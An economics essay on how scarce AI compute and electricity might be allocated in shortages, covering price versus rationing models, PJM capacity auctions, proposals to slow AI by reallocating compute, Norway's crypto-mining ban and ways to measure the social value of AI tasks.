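Martin Weitzman compared prices with equal rations in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977). In the model, the amount a person buys depends on need, on the price, and on how much a dollar matters to that person. The ideal share is what each would buy if a dollar mattered equally to everyone. Selling the good gives the rich more than their ideal share and the poor less. An equal ration removes that error but ignores differences in need. If wealth and need are unrelated, the ration comes closer to the ideal on average when

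b² × p² × (variance in how much a dollar matters) > variance in need

where p is the price that clears the market and b measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose differences in need would move research groups 20 chip-hours above or below the average, and differences in wealth move their purchases by 30. The price then misses each group's ideal share by 30 hours and the ration by only 20. If wealth moved purchases by just 10 hours, the price would do better. A severe shortage strengthens the case for rationing in this model, because p rises and with it the advantage of the rich.

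Weitzman's official can choose only between a price and an equal ration. Daniele Condorelli's *Market and Non-Market Mechanisms for the Optimal Allocation of Scarce Resources* (2013) lets the official use any rule based on people's bids and on traits that anyone can check, such as being a hospital. If people who bid more tend to have uses with more social value, the official should sell to the highest bidders. If their uses tend to have the same social value as other people's, or less, the official should ignore the bids and either hold a lottery or rank people by the checkable traits.

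The official can't just favor low bidders, because everyone would then bid low. Suppose buyers who would pay up to $5 per chip-hour have tasks worth $6 to society on average, those who would pay $5 to $10 have tasks worth $14, and those who would pay more than $10 have tasks worth $11. The middle group's tasks are worth the most, but if chips went only to bids of $5 to $10, buyers in the top group would bid $9. The official does best to charge $5, which keeps out the first group, and hold a lottery among everyone willing to pay it.

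*Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), by Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour, studies a market in which both buyers and sellers may be poor. The planner sees only how people behave in the market, and a low bid may come from someone who hardly wants the good or from someone who badly needs the money for something else. If one side is poorer on average, the planner should tax trade and give the revenue to that side. Rationing at a controlled price can be best when people on the same side differ greatly in wealth and their choices in the market reveal who is poor. For example, buyers could choose between paying a high price for certain delivery and paying a low price for a chance of getting the good.

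These results apply only partly to AI. Most large buyers of compute are companies, and a low bid from a company may only mean that its product isn't worth much. Clinics, university laboratories and charities are more like the poor buyers in the models. A government that can identify them could give them money or computing credits and let them bid. This would keep the advantages of a market for everyone else's chips. The government would still have to decide who gets the credits, but it would not have to rank start-ups by social value.

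Resale would defeat the purpose of a ration. If a research group could resell 10,000 free H100 hours at October's price of $2.74 an hour, the ration would be worth $27,400 to it, and the chips might go to the start-up anyway. Weitzman and Condorelli also take the supply as fixed. That assumption fits a few hours of peak power demand, when nobody can build a power plant in time. But a chip shortage lasts long enough for high rents to attract new clusters, so holding rents down for a year would prevent some of the new supply that could have ended the shortage.

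### When the price can't rise or customers don't see it

A price ends a shortage by rising until enough buyers drop out. This often fails in electricity because most customers pay flat monthly rates, as PJM's chief economist explains in a May presentation (Graf 2026, *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*). A household that pays $150 per megawatt-hour will run a clothes dryer whenever that seems worth paying the $150 rate, even when the wholesale price is $3,000. Flat AI subscriptions have a similar effect because subscribers pay nothing extra for another question until they reach their usage limit.

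A price cap causes the same trouble when demand is still too high at the cap. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts, customers want 103, and the price reaches the cap of $3,700. If operators of older chips switch off 1 gigawatt, customers still want 2 gigawatts more than the grid can supply. The grid operator then needs a rule other than price to decide whom to cut off. Price controls on natural gas left US officials with the same problem in the 1970s.

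A supplier that buys enough power in advance does little to protect its customers from those cuts. Power flows according to physics, regardless of contracts, so in a shortage its customers share the blackouts with everyone else. Graf calls this a free-rider problem, because a supplier can leave the advance buying to others and get much the same reliability.

PJM pays for spare capacity through auctions partly for this reason. PJM reports that the price in the December 2025 auction hit its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, which is about $121,700 a year for each megawatt. If customers paid that sum only in the 50 hours when supply is tightest, it would add about $2,400 to the price of each megawatt-hour, enough to make some operators of older chips stop. Spread over all 8,760 hours of the year, it adds about $14, which is too little to make anyone turn anything off.

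The same auction fell 6,517 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, the first such failure since the auctions began in 2007. The shortfall for the following year is 6,831 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier. The price cap is part of the reason. Developers need about $500 to $600 per megawatt-day to finance new capacity, according to an Aurora Energy Research calculation in Canary Media's *PJM's old way of getting power built isn't working*. Many of them will wait to build because the auction can't pay more than $333.

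New power supply is also slow to arrive. Graf estimates that a data center can connect in two or three years, while a new power plant takes four to six or more. High prices during that gap mostly benefit existing plants. An earlier auction, at $329.17, brought in nearly 2,700 megawatts of new and expanded generation, about 2 percent of what PJM bought. The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) points out that several years of high prices have not brought in enough capacity.

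Customers who pay these prices without getting a reliable supply are likely to object. Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction* reports an analysis which found that existing customers would pay an extra $396 million a year if all new data centers in the region agreed to be flexible, but $5.48 billion if a tenth of the new load refused and caused a shortage. It also reports a warning from PJM's independent market monitor about the "wealth transfer" when an auction clears at the maximum price and still doesn't secure enough supply.

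Graf describes a credibility trap in which high prices lead politicians to step in, investors expect this and discount the high prices, and the plants that would have brought prices down don't get built. The way out is to have customers sign most of their supply contracts years in advance, so that a price spike affects only a small part of their bills.

Royal warns that data centers buying power under such contracts at a fixed $50 per megawatt-hour hide how much they could pay, which mutes the incentive to build new plants. Whether this happens depends on the contract's terms. If a data center has bought 100 megawatt-hours at $50 and may sell back whatever it doesn't use, then at a market price of $3,000 it gives up $3,000 for every megawatt-hour it consumes. It therefore has as much reason to stop its older chips as a competitor without a contract has. It loses that incentive only if the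 contract gives no credit for unused power.

Averaging also distorts the price of grid connections, because utilities base their rates on the average cost of everything they have built, including old lines that were cheap. Transformers now cost 89 percent more than at the start of 2019, and wires and cables 152 percent more, according to American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*. A new data center that pays the average rate may therefore pay less than its connection costs. Since the price doesn't limit demand, developers wait in line for connections.

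American Affairs proposes auctions for grid access instead. A utility would publish a plan for the capacity it could add, and data centers would make binding bids. The utility would pick the combination with the highest net value per megawatt, counting the bids, the cost of the lines and how soon each site could start. Any surplus would lower other customers' rates. Winners could sell their rights but not hoard them, and the utility would repeat the auction every one to three years.

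Such an auction would discourage developers from filing several speculative applications for one project, and would reward sites that can stay off the grid at peak hours. It would still favor the best-funded companies, and the utility would struggle to adjust bids for external effects so long before a site runs its first job.

PJM believes that markets offer the most cost-effective answer to the shortage (PJM (2026)). In its white paper, it describes three paths without recommending one. The region could require long-term contracts for most demand, let energy prices rise to the true cost of an emergency, or decide openly who loses power first. Graf expects the change in energy prices to take about a decade, and thinks the region needs rules soon on who loses power first, whichever path it takes.

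## What would a ranking of AI tasks by social value look like?

Anyone who wants officials to decide openly which AI work gets lower priority in a shortage must write a rule that a utility or cluster operator can follow. The rule must define what gets ranked, when the ranking applies and what happens to low-ranked work. Different answers produce very different policies, as these sample rules show.

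| What gets a rank | When | What the rank does | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Always | Ban | Nobody may open a data center that mainly mines cryptocurrency. |
| Site | Grid emergency | Place in the order of cuts | Data centers that serve no hospital or emergency service go to half power first. |
| Customer | Always | Reserved share | A cloud company keeps 5 percent of its chip-hours for public hospitals and universities. |
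| Sector | Always | Quota | Advertising firms together may rent at most 10 percent of a cloud company's chips. |
| Kind of work | Always | Quota | An AI company may spend at most 15 percent of its compute on making models more capable. |
| Kind of work | Peak hours | Tax | Making entertainment videos costs an extra $2 per chip-hour. |
| Single job | Declared epidemic | Place in the queue | A job approved by a medical panel runs before all others for 30 days. |

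Norway is working on a version of the mining ban, and the 15 percent limit comes from a proposal to slow AI development. The other rules are hypothetical examples.

Coarser rules need less information but lead to more mistakes. For example, a share reserved for hospitals would leave out a start-up that reads scans for them.

An emergency rule also needs a trigger. Grid operators already have one because they track their reserves minute by minute, but the chip market has nothing similar. Officials could declare a shortage whenever half the suppliers they ask have no chips to rent. There was a shortage by that test in spring 2026, and it had probably ended by December. Officials would have to rank tasks in advance, because a grid emergency may leave a site only ten minutes to respond.

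### What a low rank costs

Suppose a cloud company has 1 million chip-hours to rent in a week, and its customers want 1.2 million. Officials rank medical research first, ordinary business second and entertainment last. The table shows who would get how much, in thousands of chip-hours.

| Rule | Medicine (wants 100) | Business (wants 700) | Entertainment (wants 400) | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
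| No ranking, same percentage cut for all | 83 | 583 | 333 | 0 |
| Ban on entertainment | 100 | 700 | 0 | 200 |
| Queue in order of rank | 100 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| Quota of 150 for entertainment | 100 | 700 | 150 | 50 |
| 150 reserved for medicine, the rest shared in proportion | 100 | 541 | 309 | 50 |
| Tax that halves demand for entertainment | 100 | 700 | 200 | 0 |

The ban leaves a fifth of the chips idle while people who would use them go without. This makes sense only if entertainment does society more harm than good, or if the company can use the freed capacity for something else.

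A queue adapts better than a quota when demand changes. If business needed only 500,000 chip-hours the following week, the queue would meet entertainment's full demand of 400,000. The quota would still limit entertainment to 150,000, leaving 250,000 unused.

The reserved share protects medicine without requiring officials to compare business with entertainment. The company could avoid wasting unbooked hours by selling them a day ahead. A tax works as well as the queue here, but only because officials guessed correctly how customers would respond. If the tax reduced demand for entertainment by just a tenth, customers would still want 160,000 more chip-hours than the company has.

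### Proposals to slow AI by moving compute

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete scheme for ranking AI tasks by social value. Such a scheme would need to define classes of tasks, a test for assigning each job to a class, and checks and penalties. Cluster software can enforce priorities once someone has set them, and supercomputer centers judge research projects on merit, but neither offers a test that would work for billions of commercial requests.

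The closest proposals to such a ranking come from people who want to slow AI development, which they call "pacing". They fear that AI systems will soon do most AI research and improve faster than anyone can make them safe, so they want to sort an AI company's work by whether it makes AI more capable.

Several designs in the first table have counterparts among these proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests enforcing a temporary pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference. IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional rule. Officials would set risk thresholds for automated AI research and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance to inference and new applications. A blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, combines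 limits on research compute with a tax on deploying models above a certain capability level.

Most of these are outlines. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), published on November 18, the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work in practice. Dean and Larsen had published the most detailed answer so far, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the day before. They want AI companies to publish audited accounts of their compute use, then move much of that compute away from capabilities research (work that makes AI more capable). Their aim is to gain time, and any relief for customers short of compute would be a side effect.

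### Logging and sorting the work

Under the scheme, each company would keep a database of everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours and converted to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The entry for a research job lists its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. One sample entry is for a job of 96,000 chip-hours on GB200s, with its training script attached. The entry for a customer's request lists the access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the result. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

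Each research entry also links to the AI agent that started the job, and to any other jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor could use these links to trace a training run back to the coding agent that launched it.

AI software and human reviewers would then sort the entries. Any research that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. That covers experiments on algorithms, preparation of training data, training runs for stronger models, and the staff's own use of AI for these purposes. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They mainly want to prevent a company from advancing its models much by labeling the work as something else.

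Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure shows a company that spends about two thirds of its compute on capabilities. In the version posted on the AI Futures Project's blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they pair it with a second example, in which the company has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results used for training | 2% | 1% |
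| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 percent in the last column follows from the total for capabilities, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. The figures are illustrative and the company is hypothetical, but they show how much depends on what a ranking covers. A rule that only reordered customers' requests would affect about a fifth of the company's compute. Moving compute out of research would give customers two and a half times as much as before.

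Dean and Larsen don't rank the customers. A cancer laboratory and an advertising agency both fall under "serving customers", and the log doesn't record the purpose of a customer's work. The scheme therefore has only one low-ranked class, and it can work without anyone estimating a task's value.

### Checking the accounts

Companies would publish their figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with their methods and an estimate of the error. They would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects not counted as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the sample would miss all of it 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰), rising to 55 percent if the true share were 2 percent. Even when the sample included a mislabeled project, readers would have to recognize it from the company's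 own description.

An outside auditor would check the figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor would need to check that the compute they can see serves the stated purposes and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen would start by adding the disclosures to the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Later they would put the disclosures in financial reports or under new regulations, where a false statement could bring heavier penalties.

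The proposal identifies seven points where a company could cheat, and its designers worry most about two of them. The company could do research on compute that the log doesn't cover, for example by using another company's AI, or it could pass off capabilities research as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, since employees who are short of compute will tend to resolve unclear cases in their own favor. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could deceive the executives.

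Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under a limit. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent. For a company with 1,900 megawatts, as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 6 percent is 114 megawatts, enough for about 55,000 GB300s. Dean and Larsen made this estimate about their own design, before any company had been through such an audit.

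A ranking of customers' tasks would probably have a larger error, because training code is easier to recognize than the purpose of a customer's request. Ten classes would also create many more borderline cases than two, and customers would have a reason to dispute each one.

### Should research or customers give way?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year is enough and would use it to prepare more lasting policies. They are "not very confident" in any single detail.

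Another way to hold back this research, besides limiting compute, is to make companies wait some months before using a new model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), who belong to the same circle, find that compute limits work about as well as such delays or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed it.

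Even people who worry mainly about catastrophe may disagree over which work to rank last. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who wants an AI company to do more safety research and can take the compute from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research leaves more time for safety work before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the better service customers would get once the development period ends. If the improvement in service is large enough, customers lose less by giving up compute now than by waiting longer for better models.

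In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting risk.

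Gan's regulator would therefore take compute from the customers Dean and Larsen would give more to. The disagreement is largely about delay, which Dean and Larsen regard as the benefit, whereas Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for each new capability and limit what customers lose.

### Norway and cryptocurrency mining

Norway ranks one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, below the rest. Miners use computers to compete at solving puzzles, and the winner earns new coins. This method, called proof of work, secures Bitcoin and uses a lot of electricity by design.

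In its 2025 strategy, *The data centre industry*, the Norwegian Government argued that cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of power and brings local communities few jobs and little income. It wanted to free power, grid capacity and land for other purposes, so it decided to look into a temporary ban on new data centers that "mainly" do energy-intensive mining. Separate rules require data center operators to register and estimate how much power they use for mining.

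The word "mainly" creates an odd boundary. A 100-megawatt site that used 49 megawatts for mining could argue that it is exempt, while a 2-megawatt site that only mined would be covered. Still, mining is about the easiest kind of computing to single out. Most Bitcoin miners use machines that can't do any other useful work, so an inspector can recognize them by sight, but no one can tell what an AI chip is working on by looking at it.

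Acting on the ranking has nevertheless taken years. Norway's Parliament, the Stortinget, asked for a ban in 2024. In March 2026 it again told the government to propose a ban, this time on new mining centers, and to review how further data center growth would affect society (law firm Schjødt, *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*). By August 2026 the government had still not delivered a ban, and the number of mining centers was growing (Kristiansen (2026), *Krypto-forbud står i stampe*). Nine operators were mining in 13 data centers (Kristiansen (2026), *Krypto-krasj på Stortinget*). Members of Parliament had meanwhile proposed winding down all existing mining.

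The March vote followed a Socialist Left Party bill that went much further, proposing a national licensing system for all data centers with criteria for social benefit, use of waste heat, and openness about owners and customers (Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*). In August the digitalization minister still rejected licensing, saying it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, according to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026).

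The government changed its mind within three months. On November 9, under a new minister, the digitalization ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) announced that it aimed to license data centers and make them as useful to society as possible. Tveitdal (2026) reported that day in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre* that the ministry did not know where to draw the line between useful and other data centers. It was considering a legal definition like Denmark's. *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the change may have helped the Labour government get its budget through Parliament.

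On December 3 a majority in the Norwegian Parliament agreed to regulate data centers and end cryptocurrency mining. The commentator Arne Holm argues this could have happened long ago, because municipalities and national authorities already had the legal tools (Holm (2026), *Now the Norwegian Parliament Wants to Regulate Data Centres*). Evidently, a clear ranking also needs officials who want to enforce it.

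A ban also suits some shortages better than others. Miners can stop within seconds and lose only the income from the hours they are off, so a grid operator short of power a few evenings a year could cut their power first. Norway's stronger reason for a ban is that mining takes up grid capacity all year that another user could have. Charging for that capacity could also free some of it. One proposal in Stortinget asked for a study of auctions for data centers' grid access, modeled on the country's auctions of salmon farming permits.

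### The case for a political choice

Campaigners against the data center boom want political decisions about far more than mining. In *Data Center Energy Demand Should be Contested*, Winston Yau of the Climate and Community Institute, a progressive think tank, objects that most proposals treat the growth in demand as given and cover only how the grid can accommodate it. He thinks the public should decide how many data centers there are and "what purposes they serve".

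Grid equipment is scarce, so connecting a data center can delay other projects. Yau would rather use the equipment to electrify homes and transport and to connect green steel and car battery plants, which employ many more workers than data centers and make products Yau considers socially useful.

Yau also doubts that utilities can fix the problem by negotiating better terms, because a large technology company that dislikes one utility's rules on power cuts or pollution can build somewhere else. Some of the harm is also unrelated to electricity, and a slightly lower power bill would do little for a worker whose employer uses AI to cut jobs or wages. Yau's suggested remedies include public ownership of utilities and the national moratorium on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for.

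The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes more specific rules in its guide *Protect Grid Stability*. It wants data centers to face compulsory power cuts at peak times, with penalties for those that fail to respond, and yearly limits on how much electricity utilities may sell them. The guide cites Maine, which caps data centers at 25 percent of a power provider's sales in the state. If a provider sold 10 million megawatt-hours a year, data centers could buy 2.5 million, enough for a steady 285 megawatts. The cap alone would not protect the grid at its peak, because a megawatt-hour used on a mild night counts the same toward it as one used in a heat wave.

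The campaigners have a good argument about grid connections. A connection lasts for decades, and bids for it leave out most effects on other people, so somebody has to judge those effects. Their argument is weaker for the few hours a year when power is scarce. Stopping a steel furnace becomes worthwhile at a far lower power price than stopping AI chips, so a rule that always put steel first would often protect the work that is cheaper to postpone.

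Their rules also apply to whole buildings or the whole industry, so they treat hospital software and junk videos alike. To regulate computing by its purpose, as Yau wants, officials would still need some way to tell what the computers are being used for.

### Uses nobody foresaw

The main reply to the campaigners is that officials can rank only the uses they know about. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped set off the modern AI boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. A few years earlier, officials trying to save power for serious purposes might well have ranked such cards near the bottom.

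Norway's government recognized this danger in its strategy, which warned that action against cryptocurrency mining must not hold back useful applications of AI or of blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. A guest post in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warns that a political backlash against AI could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers.

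Prices can block unforeseen uses too, since a student with a strange idea will rarely outbid an advertising company. But the student can try again when compute rents fall, or find one investor who believes in the idea. Under a ban, the student would have to persuade the government to allow it.

The objection is much weaker if the ranking only sets the order of a queue, because low-ranked work still runs whenever there is room, which on most grids is nearly always. Officials could also give unfamiliar kinds of work a middle rank by default, and let every rank expire after a year or two unless they renewed it. But in a year-long chip shortage, an inventor whose work was ranked last might get no computing time until the ranks came up for renewal.

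## Can the social value of an AI task be measured?

To rank AI tasks by social value, officials would need to estimate what each task is worth to everyone it affects. They could look at what AI companies earn, how much users would have to be paid to give up AI, what a power cut costs, or how much a task helps or harms other people. Most available figures describe whole companies, services or groups of customers, so officials would still have to work out what a single task is worth.

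### What AI companies earn

Revenue is the easiest figure to find. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned about $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Three quarters of the US users in its survey had no paid subscription, so their questions generated little or no revenue.

Revenue can misrank tasks by social value because the share of that value that AI companies earn varies widely from task to task. If they earned the same share of every task's value, even just 5 percent, revenue would still put the tasks in the right order. But they may earn nothing from a free user's question about a dangerous mix of medicines, while an agency pays them for each of the thousand advertisements it generates.

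Selling advertisements beside AI answers changes how much revenue a task brings in, but it doesn't make revenue a better measure of the task's social value. An advertiser would probably pay more to appear beside a question about mattresses than beside one about grief. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (February 2026) reported that people were using the consumer version of ChatGPT more for personal tasks and less for work, which could help OpenAI's new advertising business.

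### What people would want for giving up AI

Economists can value free services by asking how much money people would want to go without them. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 1,900 American AI users. They offered each person one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all AI tools for a month.

The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the chance of accepting rises with the logarithm of the offer. The median, the offer that half of users would accept, was about $11, and the average was $124.50. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives an estimated consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year.

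Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the newest estimate, from July 2026, at $183 billion, up 58 percent from a year earlier, although the value per user fell slightly after March.

A few enthusiasts account for much of the total. In the March survey, 12 percent of people refused even $500, and the calculation caps their valuations at that amount. If all of them would have held out for $1,000, the average would rise by about $60, or nearly half. Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, so the answers may also differ from what people would do with real money at stake.

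These figures are in one way a better guide to social value than bids, because richer people did not give much higher valuations than poorer ones. But they leave out companies' profits and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, effects on other people, such as faster scientific discovery or the loss of expertise.

The survey also measures the value of a month of access, but a shortage usually takes away only some requests. Suppose a user values the month at $124.50 and asks 300 questions. The average is 42 cents per question, but one answer might be worth $100 and the other 299 about 8 cents each. Ranking requests by value would require identifying the $100 question, and the survey can't help with that. The researchers found higher valuations among people who use AI for technical help or practical guidance, but not among those who use it for writing. Those results compare people who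 have many uses for AI, so they don't give the value of any one use.

### What a power cut costs

Grid planners use the value of lost load, which is the cost of an interruption per megawatt-hour of electricity not delivered. It fits a power shortage better than the value of a month's access does, because it measures what customers lose when the supply stops for an hour or a day.

The consulting firm Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024) gives a leading estimate for Texas. Brattle emailed a survey to many kinds of customers and asked each to consider eight possible blackouts, which differed in season, time of day, length and warning. Households said what they would pay to avoid each blackout, and businesses estimated what it would cost them. The table gives the results for a weekday afternoon blackout without warning, in dollars per megawatt-hour.

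| Length of blackout | All customers | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | Homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $3,964 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $2,039 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $1,407 |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $1,091 |

The figure for small businesses is so high because they use so little electricity. If a shop loses $2,000 of business in an hour when it would have used 3 kilowatt-hours, its value of lost load is about $667,000 per megawatt-hour.

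Texas regulators adopted the analysis in August 2024 for planning studies, Utility Dive reported. It helps them decide how much to spend on preventing blackouts, but it would be a poor guide to who should lose power first. A B300 chip earned about $5,200 per megawatt-hour at its late November rental price, so a utility following these numbers would black out homes before it stopped the chip, even if the chip was making entertainment images.

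One problem is that households and businesses answered different questions. Households said what they would pay, which depends on their income, and an average for all homes hides the one with a patient on a breathing machine. Businesses counted their own losses, which may leave out most of what their customers lose. The overall one-hour value also rises from $35,685 to $61,394 if it excludes large customers connected directly to the high-voltage network, who rarely lose power in rolling blackouts.

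### Effects on everyone else

In cost-benefit analysis, economists try to add up the effects that buyers ignore. The best-known example from computing is *The Economics of Spam* (2012), by Justin Rao and David Reiley. They estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, mostly in wasted time and in equipment and software to block it. The spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that other people lost.

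The social value of spam is fairly easy to measure, because most recipients don't want it and researchers can count the messages. Even so, the result can depend on small assumptions. In the earlier example of three jobs competing for power, Job A sends junk messages and does $400 of harm to other people. That figure would be right if 40,000 people each lost two seconds and their time was worth $18 an hour. If they lost only one second each, the harm would be $200 and A's social value would rise from $500 to $700, making it the most valuable of the three jobs instead of the least.

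Most AI tasks also have several external effects. A program that writes job applications helps the applicant, fills employers' inboxes and makes it harder for other applicants to stand out. An analyst would have to study each kind of task separately, and repeat the study as the technology and people's habits changed.

### What people use AI for

If nobody can value every task, officials might rank broad kinds of use instead. AI companies have published a good deal of data on these. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Software removed personal details and sorted the messages, so no researcher read them.

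The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80 percent of all use. About 10 percent of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, 4.2 percent were about computer programming, and 0.4 percent were games and role play.

More recent figures show that the mix can change quickly. Messages that make, find or analyze images and other media had grown to 7.8 percent, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which attributes the rise to a new image generator released in April. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, still leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, so it probably understates business and technical use.

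Claude is used quite differently. Coding was its most common use in February 2026, at 35 percent, The Decoder reported. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays as personal, and just under 50 percent on weekends. (These figures exclude Claude Code.)

Anthropic also sorted conversations by what they produced and found that the type of output indicates little about its purpose. Of the conversations that produced plans or strategies, 44 percent were for work and 49 percent were personal. For translations, the shares were 42 and 44 percent. A plan could be a business strategy or a workout schedule, and a translated text could be a hospital's consent form or a song.

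The category "coding" is no better a guide to value. A programmer may be repairing an ambulance dispatch system or writing a bot that buys up concert tickets. On weekends, Claude Code users shift away from work such as data storage and toward AI agents, gaming and automated trading. A trading program can make its owner a fortune while mostly taking money from other traders. "Advice" is an even broader category. OpenAI's classification of practical guidance includes lessons, how-to questions and help with creative ideas.

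Counting messages is also a poor way to measure how much computing each kind of task uses. A typical conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation on Claude, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. The app conversation therefore takes at least 15 times as much computing as the explanation, so a rule that put explanations last would free less capacity than their number suggests.

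Anthropic finds that token use tends to rise with the value of the work, but it measures value by the wages of people who usually do such tasks. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use 2.5 times as many tokens. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use a twentieth as many. Wages would be a poor way to set priorities in a hospital, for example, because they reflect what employers pay for a skill and so have many of the same gaps as revenue.

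How often people use AI for a task doesn't show how important the task is. An Anthropic study published in November found that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of researchers' Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But the scientists the study surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

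### Value that appears years later

Research is hard to rank because most projects produce little and a few turn out to be enormously valuable. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a discovery worth $100 million in 20 years. Its expected value is $100,000 before discounting. Economists reduce the value of later benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, which leaves $67,000 at 2 percent and $26,000 at 7 percent. Reviewers cannot reliably tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the lower chance would cut both figures by nine tenths.

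The choice of discount rate is partly a judgment about how much future people should count, and it can change an estimate greatly even when experts agree on everything else. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the harm from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 percent and $340 with a rate of 1.5 percent.

Officials can estimate the average return on a field more reliably than the return on one project, because the successes and failures of many projects partly cancel out. They could then give all medical research the same rank. But past averages would help little with a new field that has no record.

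### One model, many purposes

AI services also mix trivial and vital requests. On Claude, recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and Claude also answers medical questions. The same chips may process a recipe request and a medical question in one batch, so a utility that cuts power to the data center would slow both.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to an AI service is worth $500 and the rest are worth 5 cents each. The average is about 55 cents, which describes neither kind. If officials give the whole service a low rank because most requests are for things like recipes, they will also delay the $500 requests. A high rank would protect those requests, but it would also reserve power for the 999 ordinary requests that accompany each one.

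Ranking by customer only partly solves this, because a hospital may use one account for both content creation and health-related documentation. Both were among the fastest-growing work tasks on ChatGPT early this year, according to OpenAI (2026).

### When the experts disagree

In 2026 AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians could not agree on how much that was worth. They disagreed even though a computer can check whether a proof is right, which ought to make mathematics an easy field to rank.

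On September 11, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies' push to solve major math problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, posted in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve such problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. The signatories fear that many quick answers could disrupt this process and "destroy fertile ground".

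By September 16, more than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medalists' letter, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, had not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, while others mainly want to understand and see solving problems as the means. Gowers thinks having both has been good for the field.

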